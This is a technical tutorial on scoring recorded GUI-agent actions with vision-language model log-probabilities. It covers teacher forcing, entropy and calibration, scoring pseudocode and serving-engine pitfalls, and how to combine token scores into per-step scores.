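# Per-step log-probability analysis of vision-language agents: scoring recorded actions and finding where a policy goes wrong

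## What a GUI agent writes at each step and what its log-probability measures

A GUI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a phone or computer through the graphical user interface (GUI). It takes screenshots as input and outputs taps, clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Many such agents run on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Other software reads the action from that text and performs it. The model generates the text one piece at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, so anyone with access to those probabilities can see how likely each part of an action was under the model. The model can also score text it did not produce, such as the correct action from a human demonstration. Per-step log-probability analysis uses these scores to look for the steps at which an agent is uncertain or goes wrong.

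### The agent loop

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the loop. The model receives the user's instruction, a history of earlier screens and actions, and the current observation, typically a screenshot. It outputs reasoning followed by an action, such as click(x, y), type(text) or scroll(direction), which consists of an operation and its arguments. The surrounding software executes the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle, called a *step*, repeats.

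Take an invented phone task with the instruction "Set an alarm for 6:30 on weekdays". The clock app is open, the time is in place, and the screen offers three buttons: "Every day", "Weekdays" and "Custom". A good response would be:

```
The alarm should repeat from Monday to Friday, so I choose Weekdays.
click(640, 512)
```

The action has two *fields*, an action type (click) and a coordinate. Turning "the Weekdays button" into the position (640, 512) is called *grounding*.

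Agents use different response formats, and the format determines what can be scored. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which trains a desktop agent on screenshots from an image generator, a response contains a step number, a one-sentence description of the action and a structured tool call, with no separate reasoning. Yang and colleagues use a long reasoning trace followed by an action with named fields. Coordinates in *AutoGUIWorld* are whole numbers from 0 to 999 regardless of screen size. Software rescales them to pixels, so x = 640 becomes pixel 691 on a screen 1,080 pixels wide.

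A vision-language model cuts the screenshot into small patches, for instance 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each into a vector that enters the language model alongside the text (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*). Because screenshots take up space in the model's context, agents trim their history. The *AutoGUIWorld* agent keeps the screenshots of the five latest steps, including the current one, reduces the five steps before them to one-line descriptions, and drops everything older. Every probability depends on this context, so the same click on the same screen can get a different score under a different history window. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its context.

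### What a recorded trajectory contains

Demonstrations supply the correct actions. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, which contains 15,283 demonstrations across 833 Android apps, with an average of 5.5 steps per task. Annotators wrote a goal, such as setting an alarm for 6am on Saturdays, then carried it out on a real phone, typing a short description before each action, such as "set the hours to 6". The file for each task contains the goal, the screenshots, an accessibility tree for each screen (a machine-readable list of its elements), the actions and the short descriptions. Each action falls between two screenshots, so there is always one fewer action than screenshots.

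This data must still be converted into the agent's format before it resembles a response that a model could have written, and the conversion involves choices. Li and colleagues merged each text entry with the tap that precedes it and added a closing "terminate" action that no annotator performed. Such data also mostly lacks reasoning. Yang and colleagues count 11 tokens of it per step in AndroidControl and none in several other collections. They had a language model write longer reasoning, averaging 210 tokens per step, and kept the original coordinates. A *recorded response*, the ground-truth text for a step, may therefore combine a human's tap with reasoning written by a language model, and its probability then depends partly on how likely the agent is to word its reasoning that way.

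Yang and colleagues ran a model ten times on each step and discarded the step if fewer than three predictions matched the annotation. This removes many labelling errors, but it presumably also removes correctly labelled steps that models often get wrong, which are the most useful for finding weak spots.

### Log-probability, perplexity and entropy

Language models handle text as *tokens*: words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. Given a context x (instruction, history and screenshot), the probability of a response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

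log p(y | x) = Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₍<ₖ₎)

Here yₖ is the k-th token and y₍<ₖ₎ is all the tokens before it. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) uses this formula for text-only agents that do actuarial work, and the formula stays the same when x includes a screenshot. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

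Suppose a recorded response has three tokens ("scroll", "down" and the end-of-response marker) and the model distributes its probability as follows.

| Recorded token | Probability | Log-probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scroll | 0.9 | −0.105 | click 0.1 | 0.325 |
| down | 0.5 | −0.693 | up 0.3, left 0.2 | 1.030 |
| end marker | 0.8 | −0.223 | a distance 0.2 | 0.500 |

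The log-probabilities add up to −1.022, the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Each further token can only lower this sum, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones, and combining token scores into one *step score* requires some care.

*Perplexity* removes the effect of length by averaging over tokens. It is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability, here exp(1.022 / 3) ≈ 1.41. An even choice among 1.41 options at every token would give the same perplexity. Papers use these names differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty scores for an agent's own clicks, lists a score called "Perplexity" and another that is its exponential, which suggests that the first is the average before exponentiation. Its "SequenceProbability" is the sum of log-probabilities.

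*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For the second token above, H = 1.03, close to the 1.10 of an even three-way split. Entropy is a property of the distribution and does not depend on which token comes next, a point that *ARES* (2025) makes about multimodal reasoning models. If the recorded token had been "left" in place of "down", its log-probability would have dropped from −0.69 to −1.61 while the entropy stayed at 1.03. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the figures are about 1.44 times as large.)

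All of these numbers describe what the model tends to write, not the odds of events in the world. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) demonstrated the difference in *Certain but not Probable?*, using text prompts about chance. When asked to roll a six-sided die, GPT-4.1 answered "4" in all ten runs. In the five runs whose prompts did not mention a fair die, the average probability of its answer was 0.96, whereas a real die would give 0.17. Similarly, a probability of 0.96 for a click coordinate means that the model would nearly always write that coordinate, but it does not measure how likely a button is to be there.

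### Teacher forcing and rollout

In *teacher forcing*, a model predicts each token of a response from the correct earlier tokens, whereas in ordinary generation it predicts each token from its own earlier output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines both modes formally, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Teacher forcing began as a training method, and scoring a recorded response uses the same calculation without updating the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on demonstrations therefore raises the log-probabilities that the analysis measures, so steps from the agent's training set will look easier than new ones.

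In the alarm task, suppose "Every day" is at x = 210, "Weekdays" at x = 640 and "Custom" at x = 860, and the model writes coordinates digit by digit. The recorded action presses "Weekdays", but the model gives "Every day" a higher probability, so it assigns a low probability to the recorded first digit, 6. Teacher forcing then supplies the 6, and the digits 4 and 0 are easy to predict because only one button has an x-coordinate starting with 6. Almost all of the improbability therefore comes from the first digit, where the recorded action differs from what the model would have written. Without teacher forcing, the model would have written 210 and pressed "Every day".

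The same contrast exists between steps. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, describe offline evaluation, in which at each step of a recorded trajectory the agent receives the recorded screenshot and a history rebuilt from the recorded actions. They note that this assumes that the screens are static and that the agent has stayed on the recorded path. The history also comes from someone else's behaviour and may lack the reasoning that the agent would have written.

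In a *rollout*, the agent executes its actions, and they determine the next screen. A recording cannot replace a rollout once the agent departs from the recorded actions. *UI-S1* (2025), a training method that simulates rollouts from demonstrations, states that the next recorded screen is available only if the agent's action matches the expert's. An agent that presses "Every day" would go on to a screen with seven days ticked, which no annotator captured, while the recording continues with five. Any score on the next recorded step therefore concerns a situation this agent would not have reached. How such errors build up over a rollout is a separate problem.

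### Three questions about the same step

Here is the whole alarm task as a recorded trajectory of five steps. The example is invented, including the probabilities, which are for the recorded actions without the reasoning.

| Step | Screen | Recorded action | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | open the Clock app | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2 | List of alarms | click the plus button | 0.80 | −0.22 |
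| 3 | New alarm, time empty | type "06:30" | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 4 | New alarm, repeat options | click "Weekdays" | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| 5 | New alarm, complete | click "Save" | 0.90 | −0.11 |

Step 4 stands out. Its score comes from the first digit of the coordinate, where the model gives a probability of 0.90 to 2 ("Every day"), 0.06 to 8 ("Custom") and 0.04 to 6 ("Weekdays"). We can ask three different questions about this distribution.

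The recorded response has a log-probability of −3.22, so the agent was unlikely to produce it. The agent's *own response* is the text it generates when left to itself. If it takes the likeliest digit and presses "Every day", that response has a log-probability of −0.11, about the same as the correct press of "Save" one step later. The entropy is 0.39, against a maximum of 1.10 for three options, so the probability is not spread out much. Only the comparison with the recording exposes the mistake. A monitor in a live rollout has no recording, and both the log-probability of the agent's own response and the entropy look reassuring.

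The second and third answers can also differ. Agents often sample their tokens according to the probabilities. In about one run in seventeen, this agent would draw the 8 and press "Custom", and its own response would then score −2.81 while the entropy remained 0.39. Pressing "Custom" isn't necessarily an error, since ticking five days afterward also sets a weekday alarm. Yang and colleagues call this *partial verifiability*. An action that matches the demonstrated one is known to be valid, but a different action may also be valid, because several actions can advance the task and the recording holds only one.

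*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of text-only agents, averages the log-probabilities of the agents' own tokens and takes a more negative average to mean that the model spreads its probability more widely. This inference is sound for the most likely token at each position, which is what the study saved, because if even that token has a low probability, the rest must be spread over many options. The inference fails for a recorded token, which can also have a low probability when the distribution is narrow but peaks at the wrong token, as with the −3.22 at step 4.

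### Ranking failures and stating risks

Such a score is useful to the extent that it separates bad steps from good ones. This is usually measured by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. For example, an agent might make five clicks, each with a risk score equal to the negative log-probability of the agent's response. Two clicks fall outside the *target box*, the rectangle in which a click counts as correct, and have risks of 2.8 and 0.4. The other three land inside, with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The failure has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by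 ten would not change it.

A confidence score is *calibrated* if its values match how often the clicks are correct, so that nine in ten clicks scored 0.9 are correct. Suppose ten clicks score 0.9 and six are correct, while another ten score 0.5 and five are correct. The first group is overconfident by 0.3, and the second is calibrated. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here is 0.15.

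A score can rank clicks well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If every correct click gets 0.99 and every wrong one gets 0.98, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong clicks have almost full confidence. If all twenty clicks above get 0.55, their actual success rate, the calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5. Picking the ten most suspicious steps to inspect requires a good ranking, while a rule such as "ask the user whenever the risk exceeds 20%" requires good calibration.

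Raw log-probabilities are not guaranteed to match an action's chance of success. Custers and Aslansefat don't treat them as if they do, because models can give high likelihood to fluent but wrong output. They instead fit a separate function on validation runs to convert log-probabilities into chances of success. Kumar and colleagues convert scores for GUI clicks with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting map from scores to probabilities that never reverses the scores' order. This conversion does not always work. In their benchmark, scores computed from the models' internal activations were often the best at separating wrong clicks from correct ones, but on several sets where the agents were frequently wrong, the calibration error of those scores stayed above 0.40 after conversion.

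## Computing the log-probability of a recorded response

To score a recorded response, we give the model that step's context followed by the response and read off the probability of each response token. The arithmetic takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to build the exact token sequence the model would have processed if it had written the response itself, because a mistake rarely stops the program and often yields plausible numbers.

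### The procedure

At every position in a text, a language model predicts the next token by outputting one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. Generating text takes one run of the model (a *forward pass*) per token. With teacher forcing, a single forward pass over the whole sequence gives the predictions for all the recorded tokens.

The pseudocode below scores one step with Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running models. It follows the interface in the library's *Qwen3-VL* documentation, which covers a family of open vision-language models released in 2025.

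```
# messages: instruction, history and screenshots, ending with the current screen
prompt = processor.apply_chat_template(messages, add_generation_prompt=True)
# prompt now holds the token numbers, the pixel values and the patch grid

response = tokenizer.encode(recorded_text, add_special_tokens=False) + [end_token]
n        = len(response)
ids      = concatenate(prompt.input_ids, response)

out = model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=ones_like(ids),
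            pixel_values=prompt.pixel_values,
            image_grid_thw=prompt.image_grid_thw,
            logits_to_keep=n + 1)

rows     = out.logits[0, :-1].float()    # n rows, each one position before its token
logprobs = log_softmax(rows, dim=-1)
scores   = [logprobs[k, response[k]] for k in range(n)]
```

The input is a list of messages. Each has a role (system, user or assistant) and a content field, which can hold text and images, as Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates* shows. For a GUI agent, the system message typically lists the available actions, the user messages contain the instruction and the screenshots, and the assistant messages contain the recorded actions of earlier steps. The list ends with the screenshot the agent has to act on.

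A *chat template*, which comes with the model, turns this list into one text and inserts control tokens that mark where each message starts and ends. These tokens differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The option `add_generation_prompt` adds the tokens that open the assistant's message, so that the recorded response begins where the model would start generating.

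In the templated text, each screenshot is a single placeholder token. The *processor*, which combines the tokenizer with the image preprocessing, repeats the placeholder once for every image vector the language model will receive. Qwen3-VL cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of patches, so one placeholder stands for 32 by 32 pixels. A phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, stretched to a width of 1,088 to divide evenly, takes up 34 × 75 = 2,550 placeholders, unless the processor shrinks it first. The processor returns the pixels separately, along with `image_grid_thw`, which gives the size of each image's patch grid. During the forward pass, the model replaces the placeholders with the image vectors.

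Next, the code appends the response and identifies which token positions belong to it. The simplest way is to count the response's tokens. The Transformers library can also return a mask of the tokens in assistant messages, but only if the model's chat template marks them. In *Add assistant mask support to Qwen3-4B*, waleko pointed out that many templates do not. The mask also covers assistant messages from earlier steps, which the analyst has to exclude from it.

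The logits at each position predict the next token, so the logits for a response token are at the position before it. If the prompt has P tokens, numbered from 0, the example response from the previous section lines up as follows.

| Position | Token at this position | Token that its logits predict |
|---|---|---|
| P − 1 | last token of the prompt | scroll |
| P | scroll | down |
| P + 1 | down | end marker |
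| P + 2 | end marker | nothing to score |

Requesting the last n + 1 rows of logits and dropping the final one leaves the rows needed. In a batch of several steps, right padding would occupy the last rows, so the code has to select the positions explicitly.

The log-softmax then converts logits into log-probabilities. For token yₖ with logit s(yₖ),

log p(yₖ) = s(yₖ) − log Σᵥ exp s(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong (2026), in *UA-ChatDev*, use this formula for the own responses of text-only software agents, but then apply a second softmax to the resulting log-probabilities. If its sum runs over the n tokens of the response, as their definitions suggest, the outputs always add up to 1 and average 1/n. Their uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of that average, would then equal log n for any response longer than one token and measure only its length.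 One softmax over the vocabulary is enough.

### Choosing the context and the tokens to score

A model of this kind attends only to earlier tokens, so later steps cannot affect an earlier step's score, and a single forward pass could in principle score a whole trajectory. With about 2,600 tokens per step, one pass over a five-step trajectory processes 13,000 tokens, whereas five separate passes with the full history process 2,600 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 39,000.

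The saving is only safe if the agent keeps its entire history and the template renders each earlier message the same way regardless of what follows. Many agents trim their history, and some templates rewrite it. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, the template of a small Qwen3 model puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call if that message comes last, but drops the block once another message follows. A single pass over the whole trajectory would then match the agent's output format only at the last step. Hugging Face provides a function that checks templates for this problem and patched templates that avoid it. But the patched templates keep the blocks in the history, where an agent running on the original template would not see them. One pass per step is therefore the better default.

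The number of past screenshots should match what the agent receives in use. A window of five phone screenshots takes up 12,750 tokens, at 2,550 placeholders each. Scoring with fewer shortens the input, but it measures how probable the action would be for an agent with a shorter memory. If a step's correct action depends on something visible only two screens earlier, such as a price to copy, a window that leaves out that screen will make the step look hard. For a model without a fixed window, it is worth scoring a sample of steps with two window lengths to see whether the same steps stand out.

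Recorded reasoning raises a similar question. If a response consists of reasoning r followed by an action a, its log-probability splits into two parts:

log p(r, a | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r)

The first part is the log-probability of the reasoning's wording, and the second is the log-probability of the action given the recorded reasoning. When the reasoning names the target, the second part mostly tests grounding. In the alarm task, the recorded reasoning ends with "so I choose Weekdays", so the model only needs to find that button. The recorded coordinate can therefore have a high log-probability even if the agent would have pressed "Every day" after generating its own reasoning.

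Leaving the reasoning out altogether, so that the action follows the prompt directly, suits agents that act without reasoning. An agent trained to reason first would face an unfamiliar format, and its scores would partly reflect that. A more faithful but costlier option is to let the agent write its own reasoning m times and average the probability of the recorded action over the samples:

p(a | x) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ p(a | x, rᵢ)

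The average must be over probabilities, not log-probabilities. If the recorded action has a probability of 0.9 after one sample of reasoning and 0.02 after each of three others, the estimate is 0.24, with a log-probability of −1.43. Averaging the four log-probabilities would give −2.96, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05.

Reasoning models often have a separate message field for reasoning, and recorded reasoning has to go there. If it goes into the ordinary content field, some templates close the reasoning block before the text, so the model scores it as part of its final answer.

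We count the end marker if we want the probability of the complete response. Without the marker, the score is the probability that the response *begins* with the recorded text. In the example response, "scroll down" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 as a beginning and 0.36 as a complete response, because the model gives a probability of 0.2 to adding a distance. We usually score the complete response because software that parses the agent's output would treat "scroll down" and "scroll down 300" as different actions. If the action format ends in a closing bracket, the marker is nearly certain to follow, so the choice hardly matters. Some templates add a newline after the marker, which doesn't belong in the score because the model didn't generate it.

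### Memory

Logits use a lot of memory because each position has one for every vocabulary entry. Qwen3-VL's documented default vocabulary has 151,936 entries. At 4 bytes per logit, one position takes 0.61 MB, and a context of 10,000 tokens (roughly four phone screenshots) takes 6.1 GB. The log-softmax output is the same size, which brings the total above 12 GB, excluding the model itself.

Almost all of this is predictions for prompt tokens, which aren't needed to score the response. The `logits_to_keep` setting in the pseudocode limits the logit calculation to the last positions. A 40-token response needs 41 rows, or 25 MB, and a response with 210 tokens of reasoning and 40 of action needs 251 rows, or 153 MB. The model still has to process all 10,000 tokens, so the pass is not much faster.

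If long responses still use too much memory, the code can avoid storing a log-probability for every vocabulary entry, because the formula above needs only the recorded token's logit and one sum per position. The code can also process the positions in chunks. SGLang, an open-source *serving engine* (software that runs a model as a server and handles many requests at once), does this by default with chunks of 2,048 tokens, each of which takes 1.2 GB for this vocabulary.

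### Serving engines and hosted APIs

The main serving engines, which are built for speed, can score text as well as generate it. The caller puts the recorded response at the end of the prompt and requests log-probabilities for the prompt tokens. The open-source engine vLLM offers this through its `prompt_logprobs` setting, and SGLang through `return_logprob` with a start position. A third engine, TensorRT-LLM, has an option to return the raw logits of prompt tokens, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* lists scoring as a use for it.

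| | Transformers | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who expands the image placeholder | the processor, before the pass | the engine | the engine |
| Temperature in returned values | none | none by default | included by default |
| Fewest tokens to generate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full distribution at each position | yes | on request | on request |

The engines expand the placeholders themselves, so the caller does not know in advance where the response begins in the expanded prompt. According to SGLang, the client cannot compute the expanded prompt's length. The easiest solution is to count from the end. If the response has n tokens and nothing follows it, its scores are the last n values for the prompt. vLLM also generates at least one new token, which the analyst can discard.

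Temperature divides the logits before sampling, and values below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the probability of the recorded first digit in the alarm task drops from 0.04 to 0.002 and its log-probability from −3.22 to −6.23. By default, vLLM returns values from before any such adjustment, while SGLang returns values from after it unless the operator changes an environment variable. The description of that variable doesn't make clear whether the adjustment also applies to prompt tokens. SGLang also takes its default temperature from the model's configuration, so a request that omits the temperature may not use 1. Setting the temperature to 1 and turning off every other sampling adjustment avoids these problems.

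Engines normally save time with a *prefix cache*, which stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for other prompts that begin the same way. Scoring would benefit greatly from this, because consecutive steps of a trajectory share their instruction and early history. However, vLLM's cache does not store log-probabilities, and according to its guide the engine ignores the cache for any request for them and recomputes the whole prompt. In *Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching*, the contributor factnn (2026) nevertheless attributed a reported bug to the cache. With the cache on, some positions kept values from previous requests, so the scores depended on the order of the requests. The evidence for this is weak, because factnn had not managed to run the accompanying test and the documented behaviour should make the bug impossible. But if the engine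 recomputes every prompt anyway, switching the cache off on a server used only for scoring would not slow scoring.

A direct Transformers pass is slower than an inference engine but easier to inspect. It returns the full logits, so entropy can be computed without another forward pass. An engine can also return the full distribution, but for 10,000 prompt positions that means about 1.5 billion numbers. It is sensible to get the scores right on a few dozen steps with Transformers, then use an engine for the rest.

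Hosted APIs are more restrictive. DeepInfra's API returns the log-probability of each generated token and of 1 to 20 alternatives. Ogunsusi and colleagues report that OpenAI's API also returns token log-probabilities, and according to SGLang's documentation, its limit is 20 alternatives. These values are enough to score an agent's own response, but they don't directly give the probability of a recorded response that the model did not generate. Support can also differ between models from the same vendor, so each model has to be checked.

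If the API lets the caller write the beginning of the response, a partial workaround is possible. For each recorded token, the caller supplies the recorded tokens before it, requests one more token and looks for the recorded one among the 20 likeliest tokens returned. A 40-token response takes 40 requests, each with all the screenshots. If the recorded token is not in the list, the caller learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth token, which is at most 1/20. The method works well for coordinates that the model writes one digit at a time, because all ten digits fit in the list.

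### Errors and how they show

Most mistakes produce a recognizable pattern in the token scores, so it helps to print each token's score for a few steps before combining the scores.

| Error | What the scores look like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Logits read at the token's own position | Nearly all tokens score very low, even brackets and commas that the format dictates | Read one position earlier |
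| Wrong or duplicated control tokens | Scores are lower than expected at every step, often most of all for the first response tokens | Use the model's own template and decode the final sequence to read it |
| Opening of the assistant's message missing | The first token scores very low and the model prefers a control token | Turn on `add_generation_prompt` |
| A second opening after the response | The last n values belong partly to control tokens | Turn `add_generation_prompt` off when the response is already among the messages |
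| Tokens merged across the boundary | The first response token is missing or has an odd score | Tokenize prompt and response separately |
| Coordinates on the wrong scale | Action types score well and coordinates badly on almost every click | Convert the recorded coordinates |
| Screenshots shrunk too far | Clicks on small icons and text score badly, and there are fewer placeholders than expected | Use the agent's own image settings |
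| Sequence cut to a maximum length | Placeholders do not match the image grid, or the response lacks its end | Raise the limit or drop whole screenshots |

Duplicated control tokens usually come from applying the template and the tokenizer in two separate calls. The template already contains all the special tokens the model needs, and the tokenizer may add some of them again unless this is disabled. Hugging Face therefore recommends doing both in one call.

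Merging happens because tokenizers tend to use long tokens. If the prompt ends in a newline and the recorded response starts with one, tokenizing the joined text may turn both newlines into a single token. A model generating its own response would already have the first newline in its context as a separate token, so the merged sequence would never arise. Tokenizing the prompt and response separately, as in the pseudocode, prevents this. rLLM, a framework for training language agents, also encodes the prompt separately, and it checks that its default template code is equivalent to the model's own template. For an agent's own response, it is best to save the token numbers at generation time, since tokenizing the text again can divide it differently.

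Coordinate errors are easy to mistake for poor grounding. If someone forgets to convert pixels to the alarm example's scale of 0 to 999, the recorded response contains 691 instead of 640. The first digit still fits the "Weekdays" button, but the other two do not. The vertical coordinate is affected more, because 512 becomes about 1,230 on a screen 2,400 pixels high, and a model trained on a scale up to 999 almost never writes four digits. Other models use pixels of the *resized* screenshot, so if the processor halves the image, 691 has to become about 346. The engine must then resize images exactly as the agent does, and vLLM has an option that passes image settings to the processor.

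Counting placeholder tokens can reveal truncation. For Qwen3-VL, the number of placeholder tokens (ID 151655) should equal the number of patches in `image_grid_thw` divided by four. The phone screenshot above has a grid of 150 by 68 patches, so it should have 10,200 / 4 = 2,550 placeholders. Comparing the number of returned scores with the length of the prompt is also useful. According to factnn, vLLM once had a separate bug, since fixed, that skipped the last prompt token when processing a prompt in chunks. In a scoring request, that token is the end of the response.

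### Numerical differences

Even a correct setup does not return exactly the same log-probabilities every time. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and on a GPU the order depends partly on how much work is being processed at once. According to SGLang's documentation, logits can shift slightly depending on the other requests in the batch and whether the prompt hits the prefix cache. Training software and serving engines also use different code for the same calculation, so their results differ for the same model and text.

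SGLang has a deterministic mode that removes the dependence on batch and cache, but it is slower. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the mode slowed an 8-billion-parameter text model by about 45% to 55% in three benchmark settings with one of the engine's attention implementations. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown hardly matters when scoring only a few hundred recorded steps.

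The number format sets a lower limit on the error. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. For logits between 16 and 32, the table gives the spacing between neighbouring values and the largest error from rounding one logit.

| Format | Distance between neighbouring values | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
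| float16 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 |
| float32 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |

The pseudocode converts the logits to float32 before the log-softmax, which prevents further rounding but can't restore the precision already lost in bfloat16. The logits also contain errors from earlier layers of the network. The model may also run in an unexpected format, since vLLM's automatic setting loads a model stored in float32 as float16.

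An error of 0.06 is harmless when a step stands out as clearly as the −3.22 in the alarm task. Such errors matter more in sums over long responses. If each of 250 tokens has an independent error of about 0.03, the sum is typically off by 0.03 × √250 ≈ 0.5. They also matter more when comparing two models' scores for the same text, because the difference between the scores may be small. A comparison should therefore use scores from only one engine.

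The size of the gap depends on the model, hardware and software versions, so it has to be measured on the setup in use. One way is to score the same 200 steps once with Transformers and twice with the engine, changing the order of the steps for the second engine run. The median and largest per-token differences between runs show how large the noise is, and comparing the ten lowest-scoring steps from each run shows whether the noise affects the conclusions.

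### Acceptance checks

Three tests catch most of the errors above before anyone interprets a score.

The first check is to reproduce the training loss. The Transformers library can compute the loss of a text from a list of labels, skipping every position labelled −100. With the response tokens as labels and −100 everywhere else, the loss should equal the negative mean of the token scores, which is 1.022 / 3 = 0.341 for the example response. If the two values match, the code is reading the right positions, because the library shifts the labels itself.

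A stricter check compares the scores with the loss that the training software logged for the same model on held-out data. Both must be averaged the same way, and training software usually averages over tokens, not steps. If a 10-token response has a mean loss of 0.5 and a 250-token response has a mean loss of 0.1, the average over tokens is 30 / 260 = 0.12, while the average over steps is 0.30. Both calculations must also treat the end marker the same way.

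The logged loss can itself be wrong. Until May 2026, when the open-source training library Axolotl adopted a fix, its settings for restricting the loss to the assistant's messages worked for only one multimodal model, Gemma 3n. The other models also trained on system and user text, without any error message. *feat: systemic multimodal assistant-only loss masking* (thad0ctor, 2026) describes the problem. In a test run with the fix, only 13,945 of 59,664 tokens (23%) counted towards the loss, so a loss logged before the fix can differ greatly from a correct score of the responses alone.

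The second test rescores the agent's own greedy output. The model generates a response by always taking the most likely token, with repetition penalties switched off, and the code saves the token IDs and their log-probabilities. Scoring those tokens as if they were a recorded response should give the same values up to numerical error, and each token should be the most likely at its position, with occasional exceptions where two tokens are almost tied. If the first token disagrees strongly, the likely cause is the template or the boundary. A disagreement of several units on most tokens suggests a shift. This test cannot detect a wrong template or a badly resized screenshot if generation and scoring share the mistake, so someone should also read the output to check that it is a sensible action in the right format.

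For the third test, we replace the current screenshot with one of the same size from another app and score the recorded response again. If every score stays exactly the same, the image is not reaching the model, perhaps because the pixel values are missing from the call. If the model does receive the image, the recorded coordinates should become much less probable on average, but the probability of the action type may hardly change, since most steps are clicks on any screen. Some buttons, such as the back arrow, are in the same place in many apps, so a single step is not enough, but twenty or thirty clicks on different parts of the screen give a clear answer. The same replacement can also help to find out why a step scored low.

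## Turning token scores into one score per step

Scoring one recorded click produces a dozen or more token log-probabilities, but finding weak steps requires one score per step. The rule for combining the log-probabilities matters a lot because most of the tokens don't affect where the click lands.

### Sum, mean, minimum and fields

Suppose a recorded response of 16 tokens clicks a button at (437, 268). Nine tokens are syntax (brackets, commas, field names and the end marker), one is the action type, and six are digits. Two invented models give these tokens the following probabilities.

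| Tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine syntax tokens | 0.99 each | 0.99 each |
| Action type | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| x digits 4, 3, 7 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.12 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.12 |
| y digits 2, 6, 8 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.15 |

The screenshot is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so one coordinate unit is one pixel. The button covers x from 420 to 459 and y from 250 to 289. Model A puts 95% of its probability for x on hundreds digits other than 4, so it is likely to miss the button. Model B's uncertainty is mainly in the units digits, which shift the click by nine pixels at most, so it is not likely to miss.

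| Step score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −7.53 | −4.59 |
| Mean | −0.47 | −0.29 |
| Minimum | −3.00 | −2.12 |
| Action type alone | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| x digits, summed | −5.22 | −2.28 |
| y digits, summed | −2.17 | −2.17 |

The sum's bias towards short responses becomes a serious problem when responses include reasoning. If 210 tokens of recorded reasoning come before the click, with an average log-probability of −0.3, they add −63 to the sum, while the click adds −7.5. Ten more tokens of reasoning would lower the sum by 3.0, about as much as model A's low probability for the hundreds digit does (2.9). Ranking steps by their sums would largely rank them by the length of their recorded reasoning.

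The mean avoids this but dilutes the tokens that matter. The nine syntax tokens contribute only −0.09 to the sum but make up more than half of the token count we divide by. In a wordier format with 18 syntax tokens, model A's mean would rise to −0.31, almost the same as model B's in the shorter format. Means from agents with different action formats are therefore not comparable.

Real agents show the same dilution in their own responses. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) averaged the probability of the most likely token over each response and compared this mean confidence with click accuracy. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 click tasks in professional desktop software, the agent MAI-UI-8B had a mean confidence of 0.939 and hit the target in 49.4% of tasks. On ScreenSpot-v2, which has ordinary phone, web and desktop screens, its accuracy was nearly twice as high,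 at 94.5%, but its mean confidence was only slightly higher, at 0.952.

Taking the minimum avoids dilution because a single improbable token sets the score, however many easy tokens surround it. But it treats all tokens alike. If a model assigns equal probability to all ten options for a coordinate's last digit, each has a log-probability of −2.30, so even a safe click tends to have a low minimum. If model B had assigned the last x digit a probability of 0.04, its minimum would be lower than model A's.

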